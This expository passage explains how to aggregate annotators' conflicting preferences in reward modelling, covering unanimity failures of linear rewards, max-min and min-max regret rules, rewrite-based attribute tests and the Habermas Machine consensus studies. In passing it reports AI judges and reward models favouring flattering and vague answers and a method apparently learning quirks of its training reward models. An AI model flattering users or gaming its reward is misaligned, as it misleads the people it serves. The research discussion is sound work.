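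- The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and so is each annotator's utility.
- Every annotator ranks all the responses, which makes the failure more striking because missing data can't explain it.
- The training loss is convex, like the Bradley-Terry loss, and either never falls as the model disagrees more strongly with a vote or is strictly convex. Its value at a tie must also be above the lowest it can approach.

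They show that for any such loss, some set of rankings leads to the failure. Their proof uses three responses on which two groups disagree, plus a near-copy of each. As the copies move closer to the originals, the fitted weights approach those for the original disagreement. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but those weights score it lower. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof but say that correcting it leaves the result intact.

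The failure comes from combining disagreement with a limited reward model. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work had shown Bradley-Terry training respects unanimous preferences when the reward model can assign any score to each response. They also give a rule that ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, but allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that reverse no unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing RLHF.

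A more flexible reward model doesn't always prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can persist with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. It can also persist with small neural networks that have one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for larger networks.

Better data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity, even on responses nobody has compared, if at least two annotators want different things and the differences between responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Covering every direction equally isn't enough if the sizes vary from one direction to another. In the example, five of the six pairs trade accuracy for brevity, and the only other pair differs by 0.01. A developer could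 rescale the differences to equal size, give rare kinds of comparison more weight, or collect more of those comparisons.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs in real data in which five people ranked each set of four AI-written statements on public issues. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences. Their method can add a small correction to each response's linear score, and it penalises both the corrections and any preferences that the linear part reverses. With this method, the linear part alone reversed 0.44% and 1.72% of these preferences, respectively. Both rewards were evaluated on the rankings used to fit them, so the results don't show how well either would do on new statements.

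### Rules for people who are opposed

If no response can satisfy both sides, the developer has to decide how to balance their interests. Max-min reward selects the response that gives the worst-off person or group the highest reward. Min-max regret selects the response that minimises the largest loss any group takes compared with its own favourite. The table applies both rules to Ana and Ben's choice between A, B and D, and to Cara and Dan's choice between complying, refusing and half complying.

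| Response | Ana or Cara | Ben or Dan | Average | Lower score | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.630 | 0.48 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.635 | 0.56 | 0.220 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.613 | 0.575 | 0.135 |
| Comply | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.80 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Half comply | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

Both rules select D for Ana and Ben. For Cara and Dan, max-min reward selects refusal, which is exactly what Dan wants, while min-max regret selects the half-compliant response, which leaves each of them with a regret of 0.40. The three options tie on the average.

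Max-min reward depends on the zero point of each person's utilities, which can't be inferred from votes. If all of Dan's utilities were 1 higher, the rule would switch to half compliance, while regret would stay the same because the added constant cancels out. Both rules still depend on the scale of each person's utilities and ignore group size, so one Dan counts as much as 99 Caras.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trained a language model to maximise the reward of the worse-off group. In its test, the majority wanted positive text, the minority wanted concise text, and a single model satisfied both. This is encouraging for people like Ana and Ben, but it provides little evidence about opposed preferences, because text can be both positive and concise.

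Chidambaram and colleagues' min-max regret method starts with a separate model for each type of annotator, then trains a shared model on everyone's votes, repeatedly giving more weight to the types with the most regret. In their simulation based on opinion polls, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In a simulation that included two exactly opposed personality types, the largest regret was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for DPO, so the method left much of the regret in place.

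Zhong and colleagues show why group labels matter for these rules. Suppose half the population gives three responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled votes tie on every pair, so they provide no basis for a single reward model to favour the middle response. With separate rewards, both max-min and the Nash rule pick it. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two groups' rewards, which is 0.25 for the middle response and 0 for the others. They also cite later work showing that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under rules like these. Under max-min, for example, a group might exaggerate how much it dislikes a response.

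A developer can avoid the compromise by training a separate model for each group. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 annotators who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. They sorted the annotators into three clusters and trained a reward model for each. These models predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, compared with 46.9% for a single reward model, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The groups differed mostly in preferred length and style, so an answer with a short summary followed by details might have satisfied some of them without separate models.

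### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes Ana and Ben for opponents might apply max-min reward to the existing responses and choose D. Ana would then get 0.65 and Ben 0.575, instead of the 0.88 and 0.83 they would get from C. The rule would have selected C if the developer had looked for it and included it.

Using separate models to give Ana A (0.78) and Ben B (0.71) would also serve them less well than giving both of them C. Each model would have fewer votes to learn from, and anyone sorted into the wrong group would do worse.

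Mistaking opposition for indifference can leave one side much worse off. Suppose the developer assumes that Cara and Dan differ only in how much they value compliance. If weights can't go below zero, the closest fit for Dan is a weight of zero, which treats him as indifferent to compliance. Any positive weight from Cara then favours the compliant response, which gives Dan −0.70 instead of 0.10. The developer might also spend money looking for a response that pleases both, when none exists.

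Mistaking indifference for opposition can make max-min reward useless. Suppose Cara shares a model with a person who gets a reward of 0.05 from any response. That person is the worst off whether the model complies or refuses, so both responses score the same under max-min reward, even though refusing lowers Cara's reward by 0.80. Min-max regret avoids this problem because an indifferent person has no regret under either response.

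### Gains that people haven't confirmed

Most of these gains were measured with automatic scores. Lee and colleagues used the same reward models for training and evaluation, then rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did far worse than before, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the reward models used in training. Rescoring with different reward models is a useful check, but it can miss errors that the models share, such as favoring long answers.

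Lu and colleagues scored responses with fixed rules, which work well for checking a maths answer but less well for judging whether an explanation is clear. Gopinadh and colleagues simulated their annotators and wrote the annotators' preferences themselves. Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated their annotators, but based the answers on real opinion polls in one of their two tests. Nasipuri and colleagues used real people's rankings, but tested a reward without training a language model with it. None of these results shows that real people on both sides of a disagreement about two responses preferred what the new model wrote.

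An automatic score can diverge from what people want. The reward fitted to W, X, Y and Z scores C at 0.85 and W at 1.08, so a model that moved from C to W would appear to improve, but Ana's utility would fall from 0.88 to 0.80 and Ben's from 0.83 to 0.425.

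## Testing the diagnosis with new responses

Ratings, inferred weights and written reasons concern responses that people have already seen. A developer can check the diagnosis by writing new responses and asking the annotators to vote again. A pair that differs in only one attribute shows whether two annotators want that attribute to change in the same direction. A third response, written to suit both of them, shows whether a single response can end their disagreement.

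### Changing one attribute

Suppose the developer makes a shorter version of response A that is just as accurate. Ana and Ben split over A and B, but both usually choose the shorter version over A. Cara and Dan still split when two responses differ only in compliance.

| Result over several pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both usually choose the version with more of the attribute, or both the version with less | They agree on its direction |
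| They usually choose opposite versions | Opposition on that attribute |
| One has a clear preference and the other calls ties | The other is indifferent to the attribute |
| Neither has a clear preference | The attribute didn't cause the split, or the change was too small to notice |

One vote from each person isn't enough. With weights ten times their original size, Ana and Ben would split on 28% of the pairs that differ only by 0.5 in brevity, from noise alone. If Ana voted on five such pairs, she would have an 88% chance of choosing the shorter version in at least three.

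The result also applies only to the range the developer tests. Hana and Ivan, whose ideal lengths are 150 and 250 words, would agree when comparing two very short or two very long answers but disagree about lengths in between, so a developer should test several lengths.

Some attributes are hard to change without changing others. If complying with a request always causes harm, the developer could instead show Dan and Cara two responses that both help, one of which poses less risk to other people. If Dan objects only to the harm, he and Cara may both choose the safer response.

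### Why rewrites change too much

Developers usually make these pairs by telling a language model to change one attribute and leave everything else alone, but the model rarely succeeds. In *RATE*, a study of how reward models respond to attributes, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it had been told to change, and that these corrections distorted their measurements.

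In one example, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. The opening letter therefore made no difference, although comparing only the first two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

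RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, applies this correction to many responses. For responses that have the attribute, it averages

score after removing and restoring the attribute − score after removing it.

For responses that lack the attribute, the rewriter adds the attribute and then removes it. Both versions in each comparison are rewrites, so the rewriter's unwanted changes tend to cancel out. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if those changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, and if their effect on the score adds to the attribute's own effect without interacting with it.

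A test of the method added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. As the typos increased, the estimates from original reviews and from single rewrites moved further from the true effect, which should be about zero. The estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. On leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested.

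The same error could make Ana and Ben look like opponents. Suppose the rewriter drops important details when it shortens A, so accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and it can't recover them when it lengthens the response again.

| Version of A | Accuracy | Brevity | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Shortened | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Shortened, then lengthened | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

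Ana prefers the original to the shortened version and Ben prefers the shortened one, so they seem to disagree about brevity if we look at only one rewrite. But both prefer the shortened version to the one in the last row, which differs from it only in length. If the rewriter had padded the last version with false claims, these two versions would also differ in accuracy. The first condition would then fail, and the comparison would exaggerate how much Ana and Ben like brevity.

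In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human judgments on each double-rewritten pair, using 100 pairs each for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. AI judges favoured the more flattering response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while the human majority favoured it in about half.

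That human figure could mean that most people didn't mind the flattery, or that some liked it and others disliked it. Each participant in the flattery study judged at most three pairs, too few to learn much about one person's taste. People also preferred lists more strongly in these pairs than in ordinary training data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes people notice it more. A single-attribute pair can therefore show the direction of a preference but exaggerate how much it matters in everyday use.

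Later work tries to limit the editing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model find the passages that show a feature before another model edits them. They add the feature to one response, remove it from the other, and trust an explanation of a reward model's preference only if the reward model's score changes as expected both times. On 50 response pairs, two AI judges gave these edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 for changing the feature and little else. Edits made by direct instruction were rated almost as high for adding features but lower for removing them, where one judge's average was 7.97, compared with 9.32 for *RewardExplainer*.

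High scores don't guarantee that an edit changed only the intended attribute. In one of their examples, the edit was supposed to make a response answer the question "Why can cattle fly?" directly. The original said, confusingly, that cattle had wings or the ability to fly but weren't naturally capable of flight. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Some of that rise may have come from clearing up the confusion. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such ideal rewrites intractable and uses approximate ones. A developer can have a separate group rate both versions on every attribute and discard pairs that differ on more than the intended one.

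### Writing a third response

Single-attribute pairs might show that Ana and Ben both like accuracy and brevity, but they wouldn't show that a model can write a response with enough of both. To test this, the developer writes response C and asks Ana to compare it with A and Ben to compare it with B. If both prefer C, it dominates both originals.

Cara and Dan both choosing the new response doesn't show why they split earlier. They could have opposite preferences about compliance but care enough about clarity to both choose a very clear response that half complied. The developer would still need single-attribute pairs to discover that opposition.

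If either person refuses the third response, there are several possible reasons.

| Reason for refusing | How to check |
|---|---|
| Opposition | The two people also split when only the disputed attribute changes |
| A trade-off at the frontier | They agree on every single attribute, but repeated attempts by good writers fail |
| A poor attempt | Other people rate the response as less accurate or less brief than the writer intended |
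| A missing attribute | The person's reason names something the writer didn't consider |

A single good response is enough to show that one exists, but failing to produce one, even after many attempts, doesn't rule it out. A more capable model may still succeed later.

Votes on C are noisy too. With weights ten times their original size, Ana would choose C over A 73% of the time and Ben would choose it over B 77% of the time. If each voted once, both would choose C only 56% of the time, even though it is better for both. If they voted at random, both would choose it 25% of the time.

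### A design for the test

A developer can reduce these problems with a test in five steps:

1. Recruit new annotators and use their votes on other pairs to sort them into people like Ana and people like Ben.
2. Write the third response, and polish A and B to the same standard without changing their accuracy or length.
3. Show the responses in random order, without saying who or what wrote them. Have everyone compare C with A, with B and with the polished version of their favourite.
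4. Repeat some comparisons a few days later with the positions reversed.
5. Ask everyone to choose between A and B again at the end.

The polished versions of A and B control for general quality. Everyone may like C because it is clearer and better organised, not because it combines what Ana and Ben wanted. If people like Ana prefer the polished A to C, and people like Ben prefer the polished B, then C succeeded because it was better written, and the split will return once A and B are written equally well. If both groups still choose C, its balance of accuracy and brevity is the likelier explanation.

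New annotators matter because Ana and Ben may have helped write C by giving their reasons. They could favour it because it uses their words or because they want their effort to have been worthwhile. The writer may also have picked C from many drafts because they happened to rate it highly. Grouping the new annotators by their votes on other pairs avoids using the same noisy vote on A and B both to form the groups and to judge the result.

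If 73% of Ana's group and 77% of Ben's group choose C over their favourite, a sample of 50 people from each group would detect both preferences about 90% of the time. The repeated comparisons then show whether most people lean towards C or a firm minority always rejects it. In the second case, C is popular with both groups, but not everyone prefers it to the originals.

### Statements for people who disagree

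The nearest human evidence is about political opinions rather than chatbot answers. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind put 3,211 people in Britain into small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of the language model Chinchilla drafted 16 statements for the group. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

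About half the rounds were divisive, with members starting on different sides of a blunt proposal such as "We should lower the speed limit". In those rounds, 65.6% of the statements divided the group less than the proposal had. In 40.8% of the divisive rounds, there was at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The first result is easy to achieve, because almost any statement with qualifications will divide people less than a blunt proposal. The second is more impressive, but a person can somewhat agree with a statement and still prefer another.

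Bakker and colleagues also had people rate the statements alongside the other members' opinions. People rated their favourite statement above their favourite of those opinions 65% of the time. This resembles the third-response test, except that nobody compared a statement with their own opinion, which would usually have been the hardest to beat.

Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore appealed to people partly because they reflected those people's opinions. Quality may also explain part of their success, as the researchers acknowledge, because the best system's statements got more top marks for quality.

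### The Habermas Machine

The same line of work led to the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. The machine replaced the predicted average with a simulated election, in which a model predicted how each member would rank the drafts and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

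In 75 groups, one person wrote a statement to compete with the machine's and could earn a bonus if the group preferred it. Members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human writers had some training but weren't professional mediators.

People preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To check that participants weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher. Criticism may help a developer in the same way. If Ben rejects the first attempt at C, he can say what is wrong with it before the developer gives up.

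At the end of each round, people chose the text that best expressed their current view. They picked the final group statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3%. This is closer to comparing a third response with each person's favourite, but a third response has to satisfy everyone in the group. If members answered independently, all five would pick the group statement in only about 13% of groups.

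The team replicated its main results with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. In a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the success in winning endorsement to the simulated election. This gives developers a reason to write many candidates for C and predict each annotator's reaction before showing annotators the best one.

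Critics have questioned both the experiment and its goal. The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was more objective than it is. Hiding who wrote each response, as in the design above, would guard against this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, since Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

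Some successors change what people have to do. *Habermolt* (2026) gives participants AI representatives, because the earlier systems required everyone to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. That would make large tests easier to run, but a representative's approval of C is only a prediction of Ben's approval. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) produces several statements, each with one clear stance, so people who want opposite things don't have to share a statement.

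Other papers change how the responses are written. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used scores from language models to compare several methods with a version of the Habermas Machine. The machine did not score clearly better when it generated 50 candidates instead of one. Relying on such scores to settle the third-response test would be risky, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that varied vagueness, and that both reward models and AI judges favored vague answers more than people did.

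### What an endorsement means

People can endorse the same statement without wanting compatible things. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, one participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths, while two others thought most limits were fine. The consensus statement was that current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speeding. It addressed some of the first participant's concerns but rejected their proposal. That participant might endorse it as a fair summary and still vote for lower limits.

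Tessler and colleagues recognise this possibility and call it a "settled disagreement". Cara and Dan could likewise both endorse the sentence "People disagree about whether a chatbot should help with this" and still disagree just as much about what the chatbot should do. Comparing responses is a stricter test, because choosing C means passing over a response that does exactly what one of them wanted.

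Sometimes, though, the system finds a real alternative. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a group that discussed compulsory voting. The machine proposed that the government encourage voting without requiring it, which nobody in the group had suggested. Four of the five members ended up opposing fines for not voting, and one still disagreed. The proposal was a new option, like C, but it didn't dominate everyone's original position.

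Vague wording can also win support from both sides. *Agora* (2026), which teaches people to find consensus by practising with AI personas, scores a statement's quality separately from the support it receives. Similarly, the developer can ask Cara and Dan whether the third response gives the help the user asked for. If Cara says yes and Dan says no, they may both have accepted it because they interpreted it differently. A more specific version would probably divide them again.

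People's opinions may also change during the test. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the gap between majority and minority shares within a group grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. People reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of rounds and not changing their view in 60.3%, so changed opinions probably explain some but not all of the endorsements.

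A changed opinion isn't necessarily a problem, since Dan may have learned something. But it means the third response didn't satisfy the preferences he started with, and other people like him may not change their minds. This is why the developer ends by asking Dan to compare the original pair again. If he now prefers the compliant response to the refusal, his opinion has changed. If he still prefers the refusal but likes the third response better than either, the developer has found a response that satisfies his original preferences.
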